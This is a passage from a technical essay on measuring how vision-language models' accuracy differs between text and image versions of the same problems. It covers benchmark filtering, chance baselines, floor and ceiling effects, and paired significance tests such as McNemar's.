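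Tartaglini and colleagues next looked for where in the model the reading failed. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a fact from the model's internal vectors, to recover the coordinates of each point. The probes could recover the correct coordinates from the vision encoder even when the model gave a wrong answer. The researchers conclude that the encoder had represented the positions, but that the information was lost on its way to the language model.

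"Reading" thus covers two steps, encoding the picture and extracting facts from the encoding, and the second appears to be the weaker one here. But the probe result is optimistic because, as Tartaglini and colleagues point out, a probe may use features of the vectors that the model does not use.

### Comparing the internal processing of text and images

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how three models process text and image versions of five tasks, including counting objects and adding two numbers. They looked for *circuits*, the smallest sets of internal components that reproduce at least 80% of a model's performance on a task. They estimated each component's importance by calculating how much the model's answer would change if the component's activity were replaced with its activity on a prompt that has a different answer.

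On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap varied along the prompt, from almost none for components that processed the data (the picture or the equivalent text) to 12% for those that processed the question and 38% for those that produced the answer.

To test whether different components did the same job, the researchers swapped parts between the image and text circuits. When they swapped the question or answer parts, the circuits worked nearly as well as before. When they swapped the parts that processed the data, performance fell to the level of randomly chosen components. The circuits therefore differed mainly in how they processed the picture or text, which is close to what this section calls reading.

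Nikankin and colleagues also found that a model's vectors for an image became more like its vectors for the matching text as they passed through the layers. By the time they were most alike, the model had already used the image data to process the rest of the prompt. The researchers copied the image vectors from later layers into earlier ones and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text.

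Repeating the procedure with text tested whether extra processing helps regardless of format. The gain was smaller with text in about 79% of cases, which supports the paper's explanation. However, the reported improvement comes from layers chosen because they gave the best result for each model and task, so it may be smaller on new problems.

Every answer in this experiment was a single word, so the gap can't come from longer written working in the text version. This is good evidence that short answers are not the only cause of format effects. But in some pairs, the two versions didn't give the same information. In one task, the model had to recognise a landmark from a photograph, while the text version named it.

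### A habit or a lasting mismatch

Sun and colleagues regard the gap as largely a habit that developers can correct with a little training. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, expect many failures to persist because vision and language models organise concepts differently. They argue that no linear map can translate between the two, and that making models larger will not solve the problem.

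Suppose a vision model represents each concept X by a vector v_X, and a language model represents it by w_X. A linear map T from vision to language would have to satisfy

T(v_X) = w_X for every concept X

A linear map that sends each concept's vision vector v to its language vector w exists exactly when every linear relation among the vision vectors also holds among the language vectors. For example, if v_zebra = v_horse + v_stripes, then w_zebra must equal w_horse + w_stripes, because a linear map preserves sums.

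Gideoni and colleagues tested language and vision models on 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". In that example, they calculated queen − king + man from the words' vectors and checked whether the vector for "woman" was among the ten closest to the result. Language models succeeded more than 75% of the time, and vision models, with averaged pictures of each concept, less than 45%.

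I think this test rules out less than the researchers claim. Relations that hold in language but not in vision rule out a linear map from language to vision, but not one from vision to language, which is the direction a vision-language model needs. In a toy example from the same paper, no linear map takes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the pairs (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2), but keeping only the first number of each pair is a linear map back.

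Their other main result is that a vision-language model failed to recognise a concept that its vision and language components had each learned if the concept was missing from the images and text used to train the two components together. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* makes the same argument about linear maps in its ICLR 2026 abstract and adds that neither reasoning nor examples in the prompt removed the failures.

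The two positions are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of input. Gideoni and colleagues argue that the mismatch persists because pictures and words contain different information. Two photographs may look alike but have very different captions. An image of text contains the same words as the text itself, and for this kind of input the training used by Sun and colleagues nearly closed a 63-point gap.

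Chess boards, molecules and graphs fall between these cases, since their two notations contain nearly the same information but look very different. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models whose internal vectors for matching images and words were more similar also gave more consistent answers on REST, but they leave open whether the similarity causes the consistency.

The self-training method could help settle the question for distinct notation. Researchers could keep the vision encoder fixed and train a model on its own solutions to FEN problems, paired with pictures of the boards. If the score on new boards rose to the FEN score, the encoder must already have supplied enough information, and the model only needed to learn to use it. If the score did not rise, the next step would be to train the encoder as well.

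## What manual filtering does to the result

Some benchmark makers choose which problems to discard by eye, which is called *manual filtering*, while others use a fixed rule or the models' own answers. Scores reflect only the problems that remain, so the same model can have different accuracy gaps on two benchmarks built from the same material.

The filters that matter for matched formats check four different things:

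| What the filter checks | What it removes | What the score then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility of the image | Problems whose image does not clearly show the relevant feature | Problems with images that people can read easily |
| Fidelity of the match | Problems whose versions carry different information | Problems that convert well between formats |
| Dependence on the image | Problems that a solver can answer from the question alone | Problems that require the content of the image |
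| The model's own reading | Problems that the model under test misread | Problems that this particular model can read |

If a filter removes a share r of the problems, the scores are related by

S_all = (1 − r) × S_kept + r × S_removed

The same equation holds for accuracy gaps. It shows that a filter has little effect if it removes few problems, or if models do about as well on the removed problems as on the rest.

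*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a harmless fidelity filter. Its benchmark, GAMUT, asks factual questions about subjects shown in pictures, and a text-only version names each subject instead. The researchers dropped seven of the 1,813 questions because they still needed the picture after this rewriting. This can shift a percentage score by at most 0.4 points, far less than the 10 to 20 points that nearly every model gained on the text-only version.

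### IsoBench's plots

Fu and colleagues kept only function plots with a clearly visible property, so poor drawings are unlikely to explain the models' errors on them. In one breakpoint problem, the curve zigzags between about 100 and −100 and has three sharp corners, yet Claude 3 counted two. Over all the breakpoint plots, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right number 5.9% of the time and Gemini 1.0 Pro 1.2%.

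The check on the even-or-odd plots seems to have been looser. The function from the first section that GPT-4V misjudged passed it, although Fu and colleagues call the function's asymmetry "nuanced". They do not define "clearly visible" or report, in the main text or the appendix on dataset generation, how many plots they rejected or how often raters agreed. Readers can't infer the number rejected from the final counts, because every class has exactly 128 functions however many the researchers discarded. Without knowing r, readers can't put a limit on the filter's effect.

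The filter also affects the classes unequally. It can remove a function that is neither even nor odd because the asymmetry is too faint to see, but it can't remove an even function for that reason. The "neither" functions left in the benchmark are therefore probably more asymmetric than those the program originally produced, which would help a model that answers "even" whenever a curve looks roughly symmetric.

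The researchers describe this check for the images but not for the formulas. Checking only the images probably raised the image scores more than the text scores. If so, the models' advantage with text, which is the paper's main finding, would be larger on unfiltered functions. But that depends on how the models would have handled the formulas of the rejected plots.

### An invented example

Suppose that 20% of the plots in a benchmark are illegible. A model answers 70% of the legible plots correctly and 40% of the illegible ones, which gives 64% overall. Its accuracy with text is 80% overall, so the unfiltered gap is 16 points. These numbers are invented, as are the three possibilities below for the text scores:

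| Text accuracy, legible items | Text accuracy, illegible items | Gap before filtering | Gap after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 10 points |
| 83% | 68% | 16 points | 13 points |
| 90% | 40% | 16 points | 20 points |

In the first row, text accuracy is unrelated to legibility, and filtering shrinks the gap by six points. The second row would fit a benchmark in which complicated functions produce both cluttered plots and long formulas. The discarded items are then also harder in text, so the gap shrinks by only three points. In the third row, the model does equally badly on the discarded items in both formats, so removing them widens the gap.

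All three cases have the same overall scores before filtering, so the evaluator cannot tell from those scores which one applies. The evaluator has to run the text version of the rejected items too, which takes little extra work when a program has already written the formulas.

### Whether illegible plots belong in the test

The argument for filtering is that an unreadable plot cannot test a model's reasoning. If a function's asymmetry is too small to see in the plot, marking the answer "even" wrong would penalise the model for missing information that the image does not contain, and the error would count towards the format effect.

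The objection to filtering out marginal plots is that reading them is part of the ability being tested. Plots in reports and papers often have faint lines or crowded labels, but a careful reader can still get information from them. A benchmark of unusually clear plots may therefore overstate how well a model reads ordinary ones. It may also hide differences between models that would have shown up on the difficult plots.

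The two arguments apply to different items. Benchmark makers should remove a plot that nobody can read correctly, whatever the benchmark is for. A plot that people can read with care belongs in a test of plot reading, but it interferes with a test of reasoning, where plots need to be easy to read. The asymmetric curve from the first section is probably the second kind. Benchmark makers could keep such plots in a separate, labelled subset and report both scores.

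### Scoring only what the model could read

REST applies one filter before the models run and another afterwards. The first excludes long questions and those with LaTeX code, so the results cover short questions with little mathematical notation. A model that is consistent on these might be less consistent on a page of algebra.

The second filter keeps only the questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. On REST it makes almost no difference to consistency, but on REST+, which includes low-resolution images, it can make a large one:

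| Benchmark and model | Transcribed perfectly (%) | Consistency, all questions (%) | Consistency after the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST, Gemma-3 4B | 83.5 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
| REST, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.2 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| REST, GPT-5-mini | 99.0 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| REST+, GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 60.8 | 61.2 |
| REST+, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.6 | 45.8 | 65.7 |

GPT-5-mini misread too few questions for the filter to matter. Gemma-3 4B misread many more, including over a quarter of the MMLU questions, but its consistency on MMLU was 53.6% before filtering and 53.3% after. Its misreadings often had no effect, since even a single wrong letter counts as a misreading and seldom changes the meaning of a long sentence.

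A wrong digit in an equation reduces consistency more. The published percentages for SOEBENCH imply that Gemma-3 4B gave consistent answers to 54 of the 129 puzzles it read correctly, but to only 4 of the 21 it misread.

Even when filtering barely changes a score, it leaves each model with a different set of questions. On MMLU, GPT-5-mini's filtered score covers 98.5% of the questions and Gemma-3 4B's covers 73.4%. If Gemma tends to misread longer questions, its filtered set has a larger share of short ones, which may also be easier. Comparing Gemma's text and image answers is still fair because both cover the same questions, but comparing its score with GPT-5-mini's is less fair.

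DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny transcribed none of the SOEBENCH puzzles correctly, so the filter left no puzzles to score. Van Sprang and colleagues gave the model a consistency of 0%, the worst possible value.

On REST+, the filter also changes the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes ninth of the 15 models on all questions and fourth on those it read correctly. GPT-4o-mini leads it by 15 points before the filter and trails it by 4.5 afterwards. The unfiltered scores are more useful to someone who plans to send low-resolution screenshots, and the filtered ones to someone studying what a model does with text it has read correctly. If the filter drops individual images rather than whole questions, though, part of the rise may occur simply because fewer answers have to match.

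Evaluators could give every model the same test by scoring only the questions that all of them read correctly. But a model that misreads most questions would then remove those questions for every other model, and including DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny would leave no SOEBENCH puzzles. Evaluators could avoid this by first excluding models that fall below a minimum transcription rate.

### Removing questions that do not need the image

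Some questions about images can be answered without seeing the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, for which grey is the obvious guess.

In a matched set, questions that can be answered without the image or its description make format effects look smaller, because a model can get them right in both versions. Suppose a model's gap between formats is 20 points on the 70% of questions that need the image or its description. If the model answers the other 30% correctly in both formats, its overall gap is only 14 points.

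Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, used human judgement to find the problems that need their figures. They started with 541 problems from Illustrative Mathematics, a middle-school curriculum, each with one figure and an answer that a computer could mark. They sorted these into four groups:

- 376 for which the figure is required
- 122 for which it is useful, but the text is enough
- 26 for which it is not needed
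- 17 that lack necessary information even with the figure.

Of the six models tested on the 376 remaining problems, the best, o4-mini, solved 57.7% in at least two of three attempts. The filter removed the problems that a model might have solved from the text alone, so this score does not represent performance on middle-school mathematics, or even on all middle-school problems with figures.

This filter also discards some of the material that would be easiest to use in a matched benchmark. The text of the 122 problems with useful figures is already enough to solve them, so an evaluator could run them with and without the figure. Each of the 376 would first need a written description of its figure, which could omit details or introduce hints.

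Models can also select the questions. For *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had four text-only models answer each MMMU question ten times without its image, and required an answer even when a model responded that it needed the image. They removed a question if at least three of the models each answered it correctly more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts then removed 70 that had no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730.

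Filters of this kind go out of date. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave the 1,730 questions without the images to three newer models, which each answered between 772 and 858 correctly. They then removed every question that any of the three had answered correctly, which left 428. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on the full set and 67.1% on the reduced one. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 68.0% and 68.2%, which put it ahead of GPT-5.1 on the reduced set.

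That change in ranking is weak evidence, because the difference on the reduced set is about five questions. The filter also removes questions that models guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, so the filter would remove that share of a benchmark even if every question needed its image. Averaging over repeated attempts, as Yue and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

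Asadi and colleagues also argue that human reviewers cannot find all the questions that models can answer without images. They found that GPT-5.1 did better when they left out the image without saying so than when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, this was true in 23 of 30 subjects. They conclude that the model uses patterns in the questions that no reviewer would notice. This is plausible, but the experiment compared two prompts and did not test any reviewers.

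In Croteau and Heffernan's study, the models declined to answer in at least 95% of attempts without the figures, but the required reply format included a field for marking a problem as unsolvable. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the problem needs its figure, because the model might have found the answer if the prompt had required one.

Filtering can change scores a lot while barely changing the models' ranking. *MMGist* removed 9,465 of 23,250 questions because models did too well on them without the images. Of two more filters, one removed questions that models nearly always solved with the image, and the other removed questions with faults such as wrong answer keys. Together the three filters lowered the average score of 27 models by 20.3 points, but the rankings before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.98.

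The filter that removes questions that are too easy with the image could bias the comparison in a matched benchmark. It selects on image scores, so it would lower them more than the text scores and could produce a gap between the two by itself.

### Making a filter open to checking

Benchmark makers can filter problems by hand and still let readers judge the effect. Croteau and Heffernan began with a written criterion that counts a figure as required if at least one necessary fact appears only in it and a solver would otherwise have to invent that fact. A second rater applied the criterion to 153 problems without seeing the first rater's labels or any model's results. The two raters agreed on 135 of the problems (88.2%).

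Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement here was about 50%, so κ was about 0.76. With all four labels, κ was 0.59, mainly because the raters disagreed about which figures were required and which were merely useful.

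Later, the researchers used model results only to choose which problems to reread. They reread the ones that a model had solved without the figure and moved six from "required" to "useful" because their text was complete. They kept the others, and released the labels from before and after this review. Researchers can thus use model results to find human mistakes without letting those results decide which problems to keep.

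For plots, blind raters should not see the formula or the answer key either, because someone who knows that a curve is lopsided will look for the asymmetry until they find it. It would be better still to have raters solve the problem, one group from the plots and another from the formulas, and to keep the items that most people in each group got right. This would also correct the one-sidedness of IsoBench's check.

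MMMU-Pro has no such measurement. Yue and colleagues considered a new study with human experts too expensive and estimated their scores from the original MMMU results. They assumed that experts would do as well with screenshots of the questions as with the standard format, so the estimates are the same for both (80.8% for the middle group of experts, for example). The estimates therefore don't measure whether screenshots are harder for people.

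Benchmark makers should also publish the rejected items, in both formats, so that others can calculate S_removed. IsoBench's rejected functions would take very little space as formulas. Where the filter depends on the model, benchmark makers should report scores with and without the filter side by side, as is done for REST and REST+.

A last check is to compare the filter with random removal. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* for VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. They wrote rules that removed 54% of the questions because their answers were predictable without the video. One model's advantage from seeing the videos then grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the advantage stayed at 12.4 on average, so the increase came from which questions they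 removed.

The rules also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement. A table of removal rates by question type, like the one they published, would show whether IsoBench's check removed mainly "neither" functions.

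## What random guessing would score

A model could get 53% of a set of yes/no questions right by guessing, since random guesses would be right about half the time. A score should therefore be compared with the task's *chance level*, the accuracy expected from guessing under a stated rule. Different rules can give very different chance levels for the same task.

### Chance levels for different kinds of answer

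The simplest rule is to pick every option with equal probability, which gives a chance level of 1/k for a question with k options. If the number of options varies, the chance level of the whole set is the average of 1/k. Of the 75 IsoBench chemistry questions on Hugging Face, 26 have two options, 29 have three and 20 have four, so the chance level is

(26 × 1/2 + 29 × 1/3 + 20 × 1/4) / 75 = 36.9%

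Fu and colleagues give 38.3% for both chemistry and physics, probably because they averaged over the two subjects together.

Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* that guessing uniformly among k options scores 1/k on average, even when some answers are correct more often than others. If the correct answer to 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions is "yes", flipping a coin will still get about 50 right, but a model that always answers "yes" will get 90 right. When the correct answers are unbalanced, evaluators therefore also need to report the score from always giving the most common answer.

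Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, found a case in which comparison with the best constant answer changes the interpretation of a result. Qwen3-14B scored 20.3% on questions from LongevityBench, a benchmark about the biology of ageing. An automatic search for better instructions raised its score to 54.0% with one set of instructions and 54.5% with another, but the best constant answer scored 53.9%. The new instructions mostly led the model to give the most common answer. On the questions about mortality, it answered "Yes" in at least 94% of the responses that the grader could read.

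For open answers, such as a number or a chess move, the chance level depends on which answers the guesser considers. Fu and colleagues report a chance level of about 2.9% for IsoBench's chess puzzles, which is consistent with guessing among about 35 legal moves. A guesser who didn't know the rules and picked two different squares at random would be right about once in 4,000 attempts.

### Correcting for chance

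Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance level of c. Its accuracy a is then s + (1 − s)c, and solving for s gives

s = (a − c) / (1 − c)

This corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect result. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one way to put tasks with different chance levels on a common scale before averaging them.

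If both formats of a task have the same chance level c, correcting for chance divides the accuracy gap by 1 − c. A 20-point gap becomes 26.7 points on four-option questions and 40 points on yes/no questions. The correction never changes which format scores higher, but it can change which of two tasks has the larger gap.

A model may be able to rule out some options without identifying the correct one, so it is too simple to assume that it either has the answer or guesses blindly. A model that could always rule out two of four options, and guessed between the others, would score 50% on average. Applied to that score, the formula would imply that the model answered a third of the questions without guessing, although it guessed on all of them.

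A guesser's score also varies by luck. For n questions with the same chance level, its standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(c(1 − c) / n)

IsoBench's connectivity task has 128 yes/no questions, so the standard error of a random guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 128), or 4.4 percentage points. About 95% of random guessers would score between roughly 41% and 59%, which is within two standard errors of 50%.

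Claude 3 Opus scored 53.1% on this task with images, or 68 right out of 128. Random guessing would score at least that high about 27% of the time, so the score is no evidence that the model got anything useful from the drawings. It scored 94.5% on the story version, ten standard errors above chance. Corrected for guessing, its scores are 6% with images and 89% with text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 75.8% with images, nearly six standard errors above chance, so it must have read at least some of the drawings correctly.

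### IsoBench's results from 2024

The models that Fu and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for showing how a baseline changes the meaning of a result. For each subject, the researchers compared a model's image score with its best text score (all figures are percentages):

| Subject | Stated chance level | GPT-4 Turbo, image / text | Gemini 1.0 Pro, image / text | Claude 3 Opus, image / text |
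|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 38.3 | 72.0 / 86.7 | 66.7 / 69.3 | 71.3 / 89.3 |
| Mathematics | 44.4 | 46.9 / 76.6 | 36.4 / 73.9 | 41.7 / 85.8 |
| Algorithms | 34.7 | 54.2 / 69.5 | 37.0 / 43.8 | 39.1 / 73.7 |
| Games | 18.1 | 27.6 / 42.8 | 22.9 / 34.9 | 21.0 / 38.2 |
| Average | 33.9 | 50.2 / 68.9 | 40.7 / 55.6 | 43.3 / 72.0 |

The differences between the averages are the paper's headline gaps: 28.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14.9 for Gemini.

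The paper's summary gives Claude 3 a text score of 33.4% in games, but its full results include the 38.2% shown here, and only the higher figure is consistent with the printed average. The science text scores are for physics only. Averaging physics and chemistry would raise the overall gap by about one point for GPT-4 Turbo and two for Gemini, and barely change it for Claude 3.

In mathematics, two of the three image scores are below the stated chance level of 44.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo's is only 2.5 points above it. However, 44.4% is the plain average of the chance levels of the three tasks (33.3%, 50% and 50%). It gives every task equal weight, although the even-or-odd task has 384 problems and the other two have 256 each. Weighting by the number of problems gives

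(384 × 1/3 + 256 × 1/2 + 256 × 1/2) / 896 = 42.9%

The models' scores seem to use this second kind of average, weighted by the number of problems. It reproduces the printed 36.4% for Gemini and 41.7% for Claude 3. For GPT-4 Turbo it gives 47.2%, closer to the printed 46.9% than the plain average of 45.7%. The fair baseline for random guessing is therefore 42.9%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. GPT-4 Turbo is about two and a half standard errors above this baseline, Claude 3 is within one standard error of it, and Gemini is about four below it.

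The results for the separate tasks give a different impression:

| Task, with images | Chance level | Standard error | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, odd or neither | 33.3 | 2.4 | 56.3 | 47.9 | 43.2 |
| Convex or concave | 50.0 | 3.1 | 74.8 | 54.3 | 49.6 |
| Two or three breakpoints | 50.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 31.7 |

A model can average close to chance and still beat it on some tasks. All three models were clearly better than chance at recognising even and odd functions from plots, and GPT-4 Turbo could also recognise convex ones, but very low breakpoint scores lowered their averages towards chance. Without the breakpoint task, guessing would score 40.0%, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.7%, Gemini 50.5% and Claude 3 45.8%.

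### Scores far below chance

GPT-4 Turbo scored 5.9% on the breakpoint plots, or 15 right answers out of 256. Guessing at random between the answers "two" and "three" would give about 128 right answers, with a standard error of eight, so the model was almost certainly not guessing this way.

The baseline assumes the wrong guessing rule. The description on Hugging Face calls the task a binary classification problem because every function has two or three breakpoints. But the prompt asks for "the number of breakpoints" without limiting the answer to 2 or 3. Guessing at random from the numbers 1 to 5 would score 20%, and guessing from 0 to 9 would score 10%.

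A consistent mistake could push the score even lower. Fu and colleagues report that models missed some breakpoints or made mistakes at the ends of the plot. A model that found every breakpoint but also counted both ends would answer 4 or 5 every time and score zero. It would have read the curve correctly but failed to follow the instruction to ignore the ends.

The chance correction turns a score of 5.9% into −88%. Qian and colleagues replace negative corrected scores with zero, which would make a model that consistently makes the same mistake look the same as one that guesses. Publishing how often the model gave each answer would show the difference.

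A model can also score low by giving the same answer to every question, a tendency Fu and colleagues noticed in the open models. On a balanced set, this scores exactly the chance level. The graph isomorphism task is balanced, and seven of its 14 scores from text are exactly 50.0%. A model guessing at random would get exactly 64 of the 128 pairs right only about 7% of the time, so several of these models were probably repeating one answer.

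On an unbalanced set, a model that always gives the same answer can score far above or below 1/k, the score expected from guessing among k options. In IsoBench's chess winner task, four models scored between 7.4% and 12.4% when the position was given in FEN, far below the 33.3% expected from guessing. If few of the games were draws, a model that always answered "draw" would score about this low. Counting each model's answers would show whether this happened.

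Finally, the grader may fail to find an answer in the response. This may be what happened to LLaVA-1.5, which got none of the winner questions right from images, although answering "White" every time would have been right sometimes. In an experiment described by Xu and Chen, a model with a small token budget produced 556 responses in a row that the grading program couldn't read. When a later change to the setup raised the model's score, the gain came from responses that had become readable.

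Evaluators differ in how they score unreadable responses. Tang and colleagues mark them with the letter Z, which always counts as wrong, because assigning a random option could inflate the scores. Xu and Chen point out that the standard grading program for MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, gives credit for a random option when the response is empty.

How unreadable responses are scored affects a comparison between formats when one format produces more of them. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly from text. With images, 20% of its responses are unreadable, and it gets 80% of the others right. Its image score is 64% if unreadable responses count as wrong and about 69% if each is replaced with a random option. Both scores show a format effect, but it may come from how the model writes its answers. Reporting the share of unreadable responses for each format would reveal this.

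### Floors and ceilings

A *floor effect* occurs when a task is so hard that a model does no better than chance in either format, which leaves the accuracy gap close to zero whatever the model's abilities. In IsoBench's chess puzzles, every score was between 0% and 4.5%, and random guessing would score about 2.9%. GPT-4 Turbo solved nine of the 200 puzzles from FEN and two from the board image. These results can't show whether the model understood positions better in one format, because it could hardly solve the puzzles in either.

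The puzzles also shrink the average gap between text and image scores in games, since they count for half of the score. GPT-4 Turbo's best text score in the winner task was 31.4 points above its image score, but averaging in the puzzles, where all its scores were near zero, reduces the gap to 15.2 points.

A *ceiling effect* occurs when both scores are near 100%. InternVL3.5-8B scored 95.3% on GSM8K arithmetic problems in both text and image formats. Harder problems might have revealed a difference between the formats. If only one score is near 100%, the gap is still visible but may be understated.

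Tang and colleagues designed SEAM's wrong options to keep scores away from both extremes. Every question has four options, so the chance level is 25% in either format, and the wrong options determine how precise the solver has to be:

- **Numbers.** The program changes the correct answer by a set amount. Wrong carbon counts differ from the right one by multiples of three, and wrong molecular weights are off by a percentage, set at 20%.
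- **Categories.** For musical forms, the program picks three of the other forms at random.
- **Descriptions.** For each molecule, a language model finds descriptions of other molecules that resemble the correct one, because random descriptions would be too easy to reject.

The graph tasks also include wrong options designed to mislead. In the path-finding task, one wrong option is a route that would be valid if the edges had no direction. For chess, Tang and colleagues used only puzzles with a difficulty rating of 1200 or less.

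Wrong options can also give away the answer. In the task of counting the paths between two nodes, the published procedure keeps the three wrong numbers closest to the right one. If the right answer is 5, the options might be 3, 4, 5 and 6. The right answer is always the second or third smallest, so a solver who noticed the pattern could score 50% without seeing the graph. Nothing in the paper suggests that models did this. To check, an evaluator could run the models on the questions and options without the notation or the picture, and use that score as the baseline.

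Some SEAM scores are still close to chance or to 100%. Each subject has 800 questions, which makes the standard error 1.5 points. In music, eight of the 21 models scored within two standard errors of 25% with images. Two of them, InternVL-2.5-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, also scored in that range with text, so the small gaps between their text and image scores in music are uninformative. On the graph tasks, Claude 4.1 Opus scored 97.4% with text, and GPT-5 scored 99.9% with both text and image. Tang and colleagues note that they can make future versions harder by choosing wrong options that are closer to the right answer.

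### Taking the best of several text scores

IsoBench compares a single image score with the best of two text scores in mathematics and algorithms, and with the best of three in chess. This gives text an advantage even if every answer is a guess, because the best of several random scores is usually higher than a single random score.

Yauney and Mimno calculate how much better. Their *maximum random baseline* is the expected score of the best of t independent guessers on n questions. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right. All t guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)^t, so at least one gets more than k right with probability 1 − F(k)^t. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of right answers for the best guesser, and dividing by n gives its expected accuracy. Their baseline is equivalent to

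E = (1/n) Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} [1 − F(k)^t]

With two coin-flip questions and two guessers, for example, F(0) is 1/4 and F(1) is 3/4. The formula gives

E = ½ × [(1 − 1/16) + (1 − 9/16)] = 68.75%

A single random guesser would score 50% on average on the connectivity task, which has 128 two-choice questions. The best of two guessers would average about 52.5%, and the best of three about 53.7%. This advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows.

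The correction matters most when researchers try many versions of a prompt on a small test. Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 tasks, with up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt and at most 200 questions per task. They ran 288 experiments and kept the best score from each. Of these best scores, 255 beat the ordinary chance level, but 56 of the 255 (22%) did not beat the maximum random baseline.

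IsoBench uses the best of only two or three text formats for each whole subject, so lucky guesses add little. For a model that guessed every answer, picking the better of two formats would add about 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in algorithms. These figures assume that the guesses in the two formats are independent, and a model that gave the same default answer in both would gain nothing. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain headline gaps of 15 to 29 points.

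Picking the best format has a larger effect when the text formats really differ in difficulty. In games, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's advantage with text over images depends on PGN. With a list of pieces, it scored 25.7%, slightly below its image score. The choice of format therefore determines whether text appears to be ahead. The maximum random baseline does not correct for this because it only allows for luck.

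Replacing the best text score in each subject with the average over its text formats gives smaller headline gaps:

| Model | Gap with the best text format (points) | Gap with the average text format (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 14.9 | 9.7 |

All three models still score higher on text than on images, but Gemini's gap shrinks by about a third. In games, its average text score is only 17.8%, five points below its image score.

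An evaluator might reasonably use the best score to measure how well a model can do when the user picks the most suitable text format. To keep luck from favouring text, the evaluator could choose the format using half of the problems and report the score on the other half, where the ordinary chance level applies. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of changing one particular format into another should name both formats before running the models.

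## Measuring the difference: accuracy gaps and answer agreement

Evaluators usually report a format effect as the difference between a model's accuracies in two formats. Because the model answers the same problems in both formats, they can also compare its answers problem by problem. This comparison makes the test of the accuracy gap more precise and can reveal format effects that leave the accuracies unchanged.

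### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model answers 200 problems, once as text and once as images, with these invented results:

| | Right with image | Wrong with image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with text | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Wrong with text | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The model scores 80% with text and 63% with images, a gap of 17 points. The 110 problems it solved twice and the 24 it failed twice have no influence on the gap, which depends only on the other 66:

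(50 − 16) / 200 = 17%

To find the standard error, give each problem +1 if the model solved only the text version, −1 if it solved only the image version, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the gap. Their variance is the average square minus the squared average, 66/200 − 0.17² = 0.301, so the standard error is

√(0.301 / 200) = 3.9 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 25 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of problems, the standard error would be

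√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 200) = 4.4 points

Pairing reduces the standard error of the accuracy gap because a problem that is easy in one format tends to be easy in the other, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared difficulty. The reduction is modest here because the tendency is weak. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired version wherever it is practical.

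*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how far apart two models' accuracies must be for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, with both models at about 50% accuracy, the required gap is about 11 points for an unpaired test and about 8 for a paired test. It falls to 2 to 4 points for a paired test on scores averaged over many runs. Wang compares two models, but the same calculation works for one model in two formats.

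McNemar's test asks how often a split as uneven as 50 to 16 would occur if each of the 66 problems were equally likely to fall on either side. With b = 50 and c = 16, the formula in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 33² / 66 = 16.5

By chance alone, this number would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 16.5 about once in 20,000 times. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to luck, but the test can't show whether it comes from reading, reasoning or unequal work.

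### Equal scores on different problems

If the 66 problems had split evenly, with 33 solved only in each format, the model would have scored 71.5% in both. The accuracy gap would have been zero, even though the model would have solved a third of all the problems in only one format.

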